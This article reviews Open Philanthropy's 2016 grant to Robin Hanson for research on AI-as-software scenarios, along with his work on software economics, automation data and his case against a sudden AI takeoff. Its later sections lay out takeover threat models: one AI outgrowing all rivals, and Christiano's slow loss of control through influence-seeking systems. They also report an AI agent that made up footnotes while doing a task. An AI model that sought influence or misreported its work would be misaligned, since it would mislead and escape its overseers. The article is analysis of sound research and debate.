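# Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Robin Hanson for research on future AI scenarios

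## What the grant was for and why it was made

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, recommended a three-year grant to George Mason University for the economist Robin Hanson to study one possible future of artificial intelligence (AI). Hanson would assume that AI reaches human-level ability through the steady accumulation of ordinary software and that control of it ends up spread among many parties, then work out what that world would be like and how the change would unfold. The grant was for $277,435, according to Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, and the work would "ideally" result in a book.

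### Hanson and *The Age of Em*

Hanson studied physics and the philosophy of science and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA before turning to economics. He took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and joined George Mason in 1999. Among economists he is known mainly for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. People who worried about AI knew him for arguing, in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that no single AI system was likely to leap suddenly ahead of all its rivals.

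His first book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), came out on 1 June 2016, the month of the grant. It describes a world of brain emulations, or ems. An em is a particular person's brain, scanned and run as software, with that person's habits of mind intact. Anyone with the hardware could copy an em, so an employer could train one worker and then make a million copies. Hanson reasoned that wages would fall to near the cost of the hardware, that ems would crowd into a few hot, dense cities, and that the economy might double every few weeks.

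Hanson took the technology as given and applied standard results from physics, economics and other sciences to it until the details formed a consistent picture. Economists call this positive analysis, which predicts what would happen rather than recommending what should be done. He mostly assumed competitive markets and light regulation. His ems live in what writers on AI call a multipolar world, where many groups, firms or states share control of advanced AI.

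Hanson guessed in the book that when the first ems arrived, every other kind of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. Open Philanthropy was paying him to study one of those other kinds, a route to AI that he expected to be slower than ems.

### Open Philanthropy's turn to AI

Open Philanthropy grew out of a collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that risks from AI would be a major priority for the year. His main concern was "transformative" AI, which he defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

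In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He rated the cause very highly on importance and neglectedness, two of the organisation's three usual criteria. Tractability, the third, had long been his biggest reservation, because work done so far ahead of the technology could easily prove futile. He also had few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that his staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and he expected the cause to take a good deal of senior staff time before it took much money. About two weeks before the announcement, he and a colleague interviewed Hanson about his doubts about a sudden AI takeoff (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson*, 2016).

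Hanson's project only partly fit these priorities. Karnofsky wanted people to think through different scenarios for transformative AI, and Hanson offered to do that for one of them. But Karnofsky had in mind institutions with policy expertise that would also consider how governments and companies should respond, and Hanson planned only to make predictions. Karnofsky also ranked misuse and accidents above the economic upheaval that widespread automation might bring, partly because he expected the upheaval to build up gradually and leave time to react. Hanson's scenario, in which software slowly takes over the economy with nobody in charge, is closest to the lower-ranked risk.

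### The proposal and its first reader

Hanson had written his plan a year earlier for a different funder, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The file that Open Philanthropy posted with the grant, George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, combines a budget starting in 2016 with a project description called "AI As Software Broad Analysis", which Hanson addressed to the institute on 17 May 2015. The institute was then running a grants competition with money from Elon Musk, and it received about 300 applications. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported that the institute had invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to send full proposals by 17 May, so Hanson had evidently passed the first round.

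Hanson's application got no further. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced 37 winning teams on 1 July, and Hanson is not among those listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The judges were willing to fund economics. They backed Michael Webb of Stanford, who wanted to find the best tax and subsidy policy for the transition to a fully automated economy, and David Parkes, who wanted to design rules under which many AIs with different owners would behave well together. Both planned to recommend or design something, while Hanson proposed only to predict, but it is not known whether that counted against him.

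Open Philanthropy very probably knew of Hanson's application to the Future of Life Institute. It contributed $1,186,000 to the competition, and according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute shared all proposal details with Open Philanthropy's staff, who attended the meeting where the panel decided the awards. The staff could not publish the rejected proposals, and the panel's reasons for rejecting Hanson's remain private. Nobody rewrote the proposal when Open Philanthropy took it up in 2016, and it still ends with an appeal to the Future of Life Institute.

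### What Hanson proposed

Hanson first argued that the right safeguard depends on the situation. A safeguard that worked in every situation would be best, but it might be expensive, and people who know more about how AI will develop can choose more suitable safeguards. He then divided up what there is to learn.

Researchers can study the path to AI or the consequences of its arrival. They can assume a unipolar scenario, in which a single actor or tight coalition dominates, or a multipolar one. Their analysis can be positive, or it can be normative, meaning that they design and recommend choices. Hanson also listed three types of AI that might be the first to reach human level: a brain emulation, the product of a steady accumulation of software tools, or the result of a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. Together, these distinctions give 24 combinations. *The Age of Em* covered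 one of them, a positive analysis of the consequences of emulations in a multipolar world. For the new project, Hanson kept the multipolar world and the (mostly) positive analysis but replaced emulations with software.

He also expected to say more this time about how the transition would unfold. A partial emulation is worth very little, so a world of ems would arrive suddenly, and sudden changes are hard to forecast. Software that falls well short of human ability is already worth a lot, so its spread through the economy should be easier to trace, from before the transition to after it.

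The research centred on an AI-as-software scenario, in which human-level AI would come mainly from "the continued accumulation of software tools and packages". The costs and values of that software would follow patterns like those seen in software practice so far, and no one actor would dominate developing or deploying it. Hanson would in effect be treating advanced AI as more of what engineers had been building and pricing for decades, which gave him data to work from. He claimed only that the scenario covered a "non-trivial fraction of interesting cases".

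Hanson's plan for the first year was to collect the best available models of software cost and productivity. Such models relate a program's cost and value to factors such as the range of tasks it handles, the number of earlier attempts at it and how much the setting it runs in varies. The costs include writing, testing and extending the code, and adapting it to new surroundings. He also wanted figures on how widely programmers and their tools differ in productivity. Where no model of software existed, he would borrow one from a related industry.

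By the second year, Hanson planned to describe near-human-level AI using the same parameters and see what the models implied about its cost and value. He singled out one application, engineering such software itself, where AI would begin to help build its successors. He then hoped to make forecasts comparable in number and detail to those about ems. In the third year, he planned to refine and publish the results, give talks to specialists and wider audiences, and compare the software scenario with the em scenario.

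Hanson expected most of the analysis to be qualitative. In his work on ems, he had found that a broad, informal survey of consequences gave more insight for the effort than formal models, which are slow to build and narrow in scope. He wanted to be sure of the basic considerations first. This seems slightly at odds with spending the first year gathering models, and he did not explain how much mathematics would remain at the end.

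Hanson wrote in 2015 that in the third year he "may even write a book" similar to the one on emulations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that the research would "ideally" culminate in a book. Neither promised a book, but Open Philanthropy hoped for one, while Hanson had mentioned it only as a possible extra. Judging the grant by whether it produced a book therefore applies the funder's standard, which is stricter than the one Hanson set himself. He did review the funder's page before publication, though, so he presumably had no objection to it.

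### The money

George Mason University budgeted $264,525 for the three years from 25 May 2016.

| Item | Three-year total |
|---|---|
| Hanson's academic-year salary (25% of his time) | $64,332 |
| Hanson's summer salary (50% of his time) | $41,639 |
| Assistant's wages | $92,968 |
| Fringe benefits | $31,120 |
| Travel | $7,418 |
| Computer and software | $3,000 |
| University overhead | $24,048 |
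| **Total** | **$264,525** |

Nearly all of the budget was for people's time. Each year, the grant paid for a quarter of Hanson's academic year (2.25 months) and half of his summer (1.5 months), a little under four months in total. The largest budget item was for an assistant he had not yet found. The travel money covered one conference in the United States and one abroad each year. Overhead, which the university keeps for its general running costs, was 10% of direct costs, the most the sponsor allowed.

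In July 2017 Open Philanthropy added $12,910 to the grant because George Mason had raised its charge for teaching buyouts, the payments that free a professor from teaching courses. The supplement covered the increase, so it did not enlarge the project. It raised the total by 5%, to $277,435, the figure that also appears in Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios*.

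### The funder's reasons and doubts

Open Philanthropy made the grant largely because of Hanson himself, and did not think the software scenario was necessarily the most likely one. He had an outline and a plan before anyone there expressed interest, which made this one of the shovel-ready grants that Karnofsky had found so scarce. The staff found *The Age of Em* thoughtful, though they disagreed with parts of it, and believed that a study of AI could turn out as well. They considered him "a particularly original thinker" who was knowledgeable about economics, AI and futurism, and they liked his interest in scenarios where AI transforms the world.

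Open Philanthropy also expected the research to produce data and analysis that would help it think about AI more generally, and to give others a model for studying other scenarios. These benefits justify funding research on a scenario that may well not happen. If Hanson could show how to do such an analysis well, others could repeat it with different assumptions.

Open Philanthropy believed that Hanson would not do the work in the near future without the grant. He had planned to turn to other research if the money did not come, and the staff were "fairly confident" that no other funder intended to support the project. Hanson put it less strongly in the George Mason University proposal, writing that he "could proceed with this research agenda even without funding" but would more likely work on something else. He added that nobody had funded his analysis of ems, that it had required little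 besides time, and that as a tenured professor he could spend most of his time as he chose. In *AI As Software Grant*, the blog post announcing the award, he also said that he had never before had support for his work on the future.

So Hanson had just shown that he could write a book of this kind unpaid. But he did not correct the funder's firmer statement when he reviewed it, and his plans may well have become firmer between 2015 and 2016. The grant probably changed what he worked on, though this is less certain than the funder made it sound. Its effect is clearer for the assistant, who had to be paid even if Hanson worked for free. In May 2015, Hanson had predicted that if the Future of Life Institute turned him down, the work would most likely find no funder for a while. It found one in thirteen months, which is a reason to be a little wary of such predictions, including Open Philanthropy's.

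Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that it might later conclude that the scenario had been "foreseeably very unlikely", for example because advanced AI systems turned out to be very different from other software. A funder that wanted many scenarios examined could accept that some would not come true, but funding one that careful thought in 2016 could have ruled out would be a mistake. Open Philanthropy decided the risk was worth taking.

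In response to the same worry, Hanson challenged readers who expected future software to differ in foreseeable ways to say how, in terms that software engineers or economists would understand. He planned to describe software production in the language of economics, with unchanged software as the baseline, and then try to extend his descriptions to cover the most common answers.

Open Philanthropy wrote down three questions for its later review of the grant: whether Hanson had found a research assistant and how working with that person had gone, what progress he had made on the book, and whether Open Philanthropy found that progress useful or insightful.

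## Hanson's work on software, tasks and automation

### Production functions for software

Hanson's plan to describe software in economists' terms grew out of a continuing argument with Yudkowsky. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and Yudkowsky took recent progress in Go as support for his side of their 2008 debate. Hanson replied on his blog that a small team can sometimes make a big advance in a narrow product such as a Go program. He argued that an AI with near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy would have a far wider range, closer to a nation's than to a single product's. Software with a wide range, such as an operating system, usually comes from large teams that share tools, and no single innovation makes much difference to it.

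His reply was based on how five things vary together across software projects: how widely an innovation applies, what it costs, what it is worth, how large the team is, and how much teams share. Hanson argued that if human-level AI follows the usual pattern, many teams in many firms will build it. He invited anyone who expected otherwise to assemble a dataset of software projects and identify a group of AI programs that broke the pattern. He used this reasoning to argue against a sudden AI takeoff, but it also needed a systematic description of the economics of software. Three months later, he had a grant to attempt one.

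When he announced the grant, Hanson said he would sketch rough "production functions" for different kinds of software. A production function is a formula for how much a firm or an economy produces from given amounts of inputs, such as labour and machinery. For software, the inputs might be programmers' hours, their skill and the code they already have. Hanson would then put these formulas into standard models of economic growth to see what happened as the software sector slowly took over the economy. The formulas would let readers answer his challenge precisely. For example, if doubling the size of a program more than doubles the work needed to change it, someone who expects advanced AI to be different could claim that this penalty will shrink, and Hanson could rerun the model without it.

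He seems to have published very little of this. He published no set of production functions for software, nor a growth model built on one. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, a book chapter from that December, Hanson (2016) did offer a simple measure of automation that weights each task by what people pay to have it done. By this measure humans were still far more valuable than robots, because they earned far more in total, and he thought robots might need centuries to overtake them at almost everything. The measure shows how far automation has gone, but it does not include the cost of writing or adapting software.

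A commenter on the announcement had spotted a difficulty with the plan. Today's software is capital, like a printing press, but a full AI would be more like labour, so the model would need some way to handle the change. Economists deal with this by building the economy out of tasks that either people or machines can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the output of each task *i* as

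$Y_i = a_i K_i + b_i L_i$

where $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the capital and labour used on the task, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their productivities. Firms give a task to machines once $a_i/r$ exceeds $b_i/w$, where $r$ is the cost of renting capital and $w$ is the wage. Machines can then take over human work one task at a time, and nobody has to decide at what point software stops being capital.

In this model the tasks complement each other, so progress on some cannot fully make up for slow progress on the rest. For example, an economy might have two equally important tasks, with total output equal to the harmonic mean of their outputs (a special case of Jones and Tonetti's formula). If each task yields 1, the total is 1. Machines that do the first task ten times as well raise the total only to about 1.8, and even better machines cannot raise it above 2 while people still do the second task at the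 old rate. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like the second "weak links". In their simulation, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, yet output is only 4% higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. They stress that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they estimated past automation by querying ChatGPT.

This is close to the second half of Hanson's plan. The first half, the engineering detail, is still missing, because Jones and Tonetti treat machines simply as capital that improves faster than people do. Hanson, a former programmer, was unusually well placed to supply it.

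### Tangled tasks

Hanson wrote about software mostly in prose. In *A Tangled Task Future*, a blog post of uncertain date, he explained why automation reaches some tasks long before others and argued that minds like ours might keep working far into the future.

Hanson pictured all the work in an economy as a network of tasks. The more careful and detailed the coordination two tasks need, the stronger their connection. A task is "tangled" if it sits in a densely connected region of the network, so a task with few links can still be tangled if they lead to heavily connected tasks. Hanson also counted links to the physical world, so someone working alone in messy, changeable surroundings may have a tangled task too. He put management, selling, resolving conflicts and creative thinking among the more tangled tasks, and monitoring, moving objects and operating machines among the less tangled.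 He did not say how he had measured this.

A hospital illustrates why the connections matter. Printing patients' wristbands depends on one other task, admissions. Scheduling operations depends on eight: the surgeons' rota, the anaesthetists' rota, the nurses' rota, theatre cleaning, instrument sterilising, laboratory tests, bed allocation and emergency admissions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program for either job costs $10,000 to write, plus $3,000 for each task it must connect to, and would save $20,000. The wristband program would be worth buying at $13,000, but the scheduling program would cost $34,000, which is more than it would save.

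Upkeep widens the gap between the two programs. If each neighbouring task changes once every two years, the wristband program needs one repair in that time and the scheduling program needs eight. The eight neighbours may also depend on one another, in up to 28 pairs, so a change made to fit one of them can cause problems for several others.

The hospital's calculation changes as it automates neighbouring tasks for other reasons. If each task then sends out its information in a standard form and costs only $1,000 to connect, the scheduling program comes to $18,000. It is then worth buying, provided that upkeep has fallen too, even though nobody has invented a better way to schedule operations. In *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson (2019) compared this process to settlers spreading over a continent, where land becomes worth clearing once there are neighbours to trade with.

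Hanson's forecast about human-like workers depends on two further premises. The first is that large software systems grow more tangled as programmers adapt them to new circumstances, until it is easier to start again. Programmers can "refactor" a system, reorganising its code without changing what it does, but Hanson thought this only delayed the need to start again. The second premise is that the human mind is much better integrated than any large program. Evolution could fit only a limited number of tools into the mind but had a very long time to connect them. Programmers have written substitutes for many of those tools one by one, but Hanson thought programmers had little idea how to make the substitutes work together as well as the tools do in a brain.

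Human minds also have the advantage of being established already. Language, law, firms and most tools developed around them, and a replacement would have to fit in with all of these. Their disadvantage is that they run only on brains, while artificial hardware keeps improving. Hanson accepted that if this never changed, machines would eventually do everything better and more cheaply. Brain emulations would change it by letting the software of the human mind run on the same hardware as competing software. He concluded that descendants of human minds might keep doing the most tangled work, even in a competitive world where nobody protected them.

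### Would human-like minds last?

The forecast is about emulations and what they might turn into, and it gives biological workers no reason to expect jobs. It also fits poorly with the scenario Hanson was studying under the grant, in which ordinary software reaches human level before emulations arrive. By then, software would already be doing many of the tangled tasks, and firms and laws would have begun to adapt to it, so software might have the advantage of being established first.

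Hanson's comparison of human minds with old software is sound but limited. Companies do keep systems that nobody would design today, because they are so hard to replace. The programmer Simon Willison said in September 2026 that a team rewriting a system tends to go months or years without results, then launch a new one that handles a few functions, leaving the company running both. But a company that keeps its old payroll program may still build everything new on something else. Being hard to replace protects human minds in the work they already do, but new kinds of work could go to other software from the start.

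Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?* responds to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who had pointed out that the Linux operating system and the Apache web server have grown more flexible through decades of patching. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture from its content, the part that people can change without disturbing the rest. He suggested that Linux and Apache have lasted because their architecture suits a stable problem. When the problem changes enough, people have to start over. By this reasoning, human minds should last only while the work around them stays much the same, but Hanson expects automation to keep changing that work, because each task that machines take over makes neighbouring tasks more regular and easier for other machines.

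He returned to the subject in August 2025 on *Commit & Push*, a podcast for software developers. In the episode, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he said of software systems that in the end "we usually just throw them away". *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, a write-up by Scalable Path, the company behind the podcast, reports his view that very few systems survive 40 to 50 years without a complete rebuild. He distinguishes rot, which sets in even when programmers work carefully, from "technical debt", the problems left by shortcuts, which programmers can later fix. He also observed that half the companies in the S&P 500 share index were not in it twenty years ago, and that society stays healthy by replacing old firms. If replacement keeps large systems healthy, the same should apply to human minds unless there is some special reason it doesn't.

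Hanson believes that individual minds also become less flexible with experience. A partial answer is that an employer could always start again from a copy of a younger emulation, so the basic design could remain in use even as individual minds rotted. The design would still have to compete with everything that engineers invent later. Hanson's best argument on this point is the one about integration, which would hold even if nothing had ever adapted to human minds. That argument would fail if engineers, or a training process, produced software that was just as well integrated.

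In August 2017, Hanson ran two informal polls of his Twitter followers to find out why people expected human-like software to lose. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* reports that only a quarter of them expected it to lose badly to familiar kinds of software running on the same hardware. Most of the pessimism came from a belief that wholly new kinds would appear. Hanson answered that a new kind would start with a handicap, since nobody would yet have invested in it or adapted other systems to it. That is true, but steam engines and computers started with the same handicap and overcame it. The polls measured only his followers' beliefs, so they cannot settle which software would win.

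A commenter on the same post suggested that employers would strip emulations down to the parts each job needed, so that a help-line worker, for example, would feel no insult however much callers swore. Another replied that speech and higher thought would remain useful in any organisation. Hanson expected "something recognizably like us" to survive, which is loose enough to cover both outcomes, since a mind could keep human language and attention while losing most of what people value in being human.

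### Automation in 832 kinds of job

Hanson's most careful empirical work on the subject was with Keller Scholl, a student at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Many people then believed that an automation revolution had begun. In a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019, a moderator told the candidates that about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation within ten years. Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for early signs of such a revolution in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*. *Economics Letters* published a much shorter version in 2020.

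They used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which includes ratings of how automated each job is. Their sample had 1,505 expert reports on 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019. They first tried to predict those ratings from pay, employment and two measures other researchers had built to identify the jobs most vulnerable to automation. In simple theory, firms gain more from automating a job if it is well paid and many people do it, and the data fit this. Together, though, these predictors accounted for only about 15% of the variation in automation between reports (an R² of about 0.15).

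The 25 most useful of 251 other job features reached about 0.55, and adding the first set of predictors helped little. Choosing the best 25 from so many inflates that figure somewhat, but probably not enough to explain so wide a gap. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Repetitive tasks and controlled indoor conditions also went with more automation, while creative thinking, mathematics and close physical contact with people went with less. This pattern is typical of traditional machinery, and these features predicted automation as well at the end of the period as at the beginning.

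Average reported automation did not change significantly in twenty years. However, according to *Automation*, Hanson's summary of the working paper, the features of jobs became more suited to automation, by enough to raise it by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a job from the middle of the ranking to above roughly 63% of the others. Hanson explained the shift by comparing automation to settlement, with each automated task making the next easier to automate.

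These two findings are hard to reconcile, because if the same features predicted automation throughout and jobs came to have more of them, reported automation should have risen. Scholl and Hanson acknowledged that the experts' standards might have changed. A job that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary by 2019, so automation could have increased greatly without raising the averages. The finding that the predictors stayed the same is more reliable, because it depends on comparing jobs with one another, and a general change in standards would affect them all.

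On average, pay and employment did not change in jobs that became more automated. From this, Scholl and Hanson suggested that workers have "little to fear" from an automation revolution if one does come, which goes well beyond their evidence. They had fewer than two reports per job on average, so their measure of change in any one job was crude, making real effects harder to detect. An average near zero can also hide gains in some jobs and losses in others. Most importantly, they had found no revolution, and the effects of ordinary automation may be a poor guide to what a revolution would do.

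### What language models change

The study's data end three years before ChatGPT's release and describe machines that were bad at creative thinking and mathematics, which language models have since become good at. If these models are changing which jobs get automated, the old predictors should start to fail, but data from before 2020 could not show this. The method still suits the question. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson proposed tracking the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress.

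In a May 2025 note added to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson wrote that, according to Scholl, five more years of data did not change the results much. That should take the data to about 2024, but he gave no figures. If reports kept arriving at the earlier rate, fewer than half of the jobs would have a new report from those five years, and many of those reports would predate ChatGPT. The update is mild evidence against a sudden change before 2024 and almost no evidence about the much more capable systems that came later.

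Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 had matched experienced professionals on GDPval, an OpenAI test built from realistic tasks in many occupations, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The writer, a researcher at Epoch AI, then gave AI agents three pieces of his own work. One agent built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but with wrong results and missing parts. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third task, which takes about two hours, was to move a finished article from one website to others. The best attempt copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

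The last failure partly supports Hanson, because the chore was hard for the agent for the kind of reason he described: it ran across several systems, each with its own quirks. But it also counts against him, because he had listed using computers among the less tangled tasks, which automation should reach early. The experiment covered only one person's job, and much stronger agents have since replaced the ones tested. The experimenter expected even odds of success on the website chore by mid-2028, and thought his own work would shift to whatever AI still did badly.

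Such shifts can hide a good deal of automation from anyone who only counts jobs. Freund and Mann (2025) point out that large numbers of weavers kept working after the power loom arrived, but spent more of their time fixing machines and coordinating work. Whether a change like this helps workers depends on which tasks are automated. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automating the same task can make the remaining work more expert in one occupation and less expert in another. An average across 832 jobs, like Scholl and Hanson's, could miss both effects.

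Hanson expects programmers to benefit from AI, at least for a while. On the 2025 podcast he said that if AI makes a programmer ten times more productive, their wages should rise a lot, because the demand for software is almost limitless. That is a strong assumption, because if the price of software fell by 90%, programmers as a group would earn more only if customers bought more than ten times as much. Programmers would also have to remain necessary, and Scalable Path, in its account of the conversation, expects entry-level coding to disappear first.

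## Hanson's case against a sudden AI takeoff

Hanson's forecasts about tasks and wages assume that many firms and people continue to share the economy while machines improve. If one AI system could outgrow everyone else within days or weeks, those forecasts would be irrelevant. Hanson and Yudkowsky call such an event "foom", and Open Philanthropy's notes call it a "hard takeoff".

Arguments about a sudden AI takeoff, or "foom", tend to conflate how fast AI improves, whether one system pulls far ahead of the others, and when AI reaches human level. Hanson addressed these questions separately. In a March 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he agreed with most people working on AI risk that change would be rapid once AI could replace nearly all human workers. But he expected that change to spread across the world rather than be concentrated in one system. He also thought that human-level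 AI was probably a century or more away. His view that no single system will take over does not depend on that estimate.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists mostly of the posts from the original debate. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to make further improvements, and keep the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

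The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the team never became especially productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

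Yudkowsky thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. That feedback was weak for Engelbart, but Yudkowsky believed it had let human brains take over the world, and he expected it to be strong in an AI that redesigned itself. When Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead, such as whether rivals can copy it and whether they need things from each other, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added more. They differed mainly over how much each factor would matter for AI.

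### What Hanson told Open Philanthropy

On 20 April 2016, two months before the grant, Hanson explained his doubts about a sudden takeoff to Karnofsky and his colleague Alexander Berger. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he first summarised the view he rejected. On that view, human intelligence depends on fairly few algorithms or large-scale features of the brain, so a single insight could greatly improve AI and make the next insight easier to find.

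Hanson's main objection was that the brain seems to have many modules with different structures, and one mental task may use many of them. The more modules there are, the less the whole gains when one of them improves. As an illustration (the numbers are not Hanson's), suppose that *n* modules take equal shares of the time a task needs. If one module becomes twice as fast, the speed of the whole is multiplied by

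$\dfrac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{2n}}$

The gain is about 33% with two modules, 5% with ten and 0.5% with a hundred.

Open Philanthropy's staff questioned the calculation's assumption that improvements come one module at a time. They found it more plausible that a few insights would produce a system able to learn the rest than that they would directly improve performance everywhere. The finished AI might be very complicated, but it would have acquired that complexity by learning. In the illustration, a better way of learning could halve the time of every module at once, which would double the speed of the whole system whether it had two modules or a hundred.

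Language models have since strengthened the staff's argument. Hanson himself wrote in May 2022 that recent systems did well on an impressively wide range of tasks using relatively simple architectures, basic algorithms and enormous amounts of data (*Foom Update*, reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's writing, *Our Future*). The trained models may well contain many specialised parts, as he would expect, but programmers did not have to design them one by one.

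Hanson's next premise was that complex systems, such as organisms, economies and large programs, mostly improve through many small changes to details. He expected the same of minds. As in his grant proposal, he used past software as the baseline. He added that economists' models often contain quantities that could in theory drive each other up explosively, but that this rarely happens in practice. He thought people who had spent their careers in computing found such explosive growth more plausible than economists did.

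Finally, Hanson argued that even a large advance would not leave everyone else behind, because others would copy it or trade for what it produced. Early humans displaced other species, which could neither copy them nor trade with them. But farming and industry spread, and Europe still needed to trade with the rest of the world when it led the Industrial Revolution. A hard takeoff would require an AI that needed nothing from anyone else in any field.

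This is the strongest part of the case for a world with many powerful AIs, but it depends on timing. Rivals had decades to copy the steam engine. If an AI's abilities doubled every week, a rival that took two months to copy its methods would be far behind by the time it finished. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up enormously, and that a large community of AIs might advance faster than people by learning from each other. But he thought it very unlikely that a single AI would cause such a speedup.

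### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

The debate resumed in October 2017, during the grant, when DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero. This version of its Go program learned without human games or hand-built features and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky argued that this supported his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He understood Hanson to be relying on accumulated human knowledge, and on a market of specialised suppliers, to keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it from fairly simple parts. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that the program was not a general AI.

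Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He saw no reason to think it was the last one needed to match people across the economy. He later compared it to one big earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

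The comparison works well for earthquakes because seismologists have long records of their sizes. Nobody had a similar record for advances in AI, so in March 2018 Hanson suggested using citations. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share. He quoted a *Science* paper which found that citations in most disciplines follow nearly the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson predicted that citations to recent machine learning papers would fit that curve too, and said that a clear deviation could change his mind.

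A few days later, he added the objection that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size. Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 3, 2 and 1, and in another field 100, 10 and 1. If researchers in both fields give 60% of their citations to the best paper, 30% to the next and 10% to the last, their citation data would look identical. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way and wanted clear evidence for it. But the near-uniformity he found striking would also appear if citations could not measure lumpiness. He suggested patent values as more direct evidence.

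Commenters at Overcoming Bias raised other objections. Some pointed out that companies may keep their biggest advances secret. Hanson answered that people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results, so published results were a fair place to look. Another reader brought up the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons. This objection is harder to dismiss, because a bibliography of nuclear physics might look ordinary right up to the first test. Hanson also addressed the suggestion that AI would be different because it could improve itself. He said that an advance allowing more self-improvement was just a larger lump, and that his critics were claiming such lumps existed.

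### Services, and failures without a takeover

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a February 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discussed *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, such as translating, planning and testing software, and thought this safer than one agent that does everything. Hanson distinguished Drexler's argument, that tasks come in small pieces, from his own, that innovations do.

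The critics Hanson quoted thought efficiency would favour larger pieces. Rohin Shah wrote that in deep learning, systems trained to do a whole job usually end up beating systems assembled from parts. He expected services to come first and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Peter McCluskey thought having people check every subtask might delay a cure for cancer by hours or months. He knew of no realistic case in which he expected such a delay to strongly tempt people to use an agent instead, but this one came close enough to unsettle him. Another critic doubted that complex work divides neatly, and thought services needing similar abilities would merge.

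Hanson compared this to the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Firms grow when work needs tight coordination or is hard to put in a contract, but otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. Shah has turned out to be closer to the truth about the size of services, since the same general model now writes code, translates and plans. But several companies sell such models. One model can therefore handle many tasks while the market stays divided, which Hanson's comparison with firms allows for.

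Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed a different challenge that did not depend on a sudden takeoff. His *What failure looks like* (2019) described a slow loss of control. Machine learning would get very good at improving whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, while drifting away from what people want. Systems that seek influence could also become entrenched and eventually fail together.

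Hanson read this as a claim about agency, the economics of hiring someone whose work you cannot fully observe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, an April 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, he objected that economists had not found smarter agents to be worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the employer still loses only a modest amount. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who would not obviously be better off choosing stupid advisers.

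These models are weaker support than they seem. Most also assume a very capable employer who knows everything the agent might do, so little can be inferred from them about an employer whom the agent can outthink. Christiano also did not think he was describing an agency problem. In the later interview with AI Impacts, Hanson recalled being baffled when Christiano told him that the worry was about the redistribution of wealth. AIs could earn ordinary rewards for useful work and still end up with most of the influence over the future. Hanson had acknowledged that possibility in his post, but as a familiar concern separate from the one he was answering.

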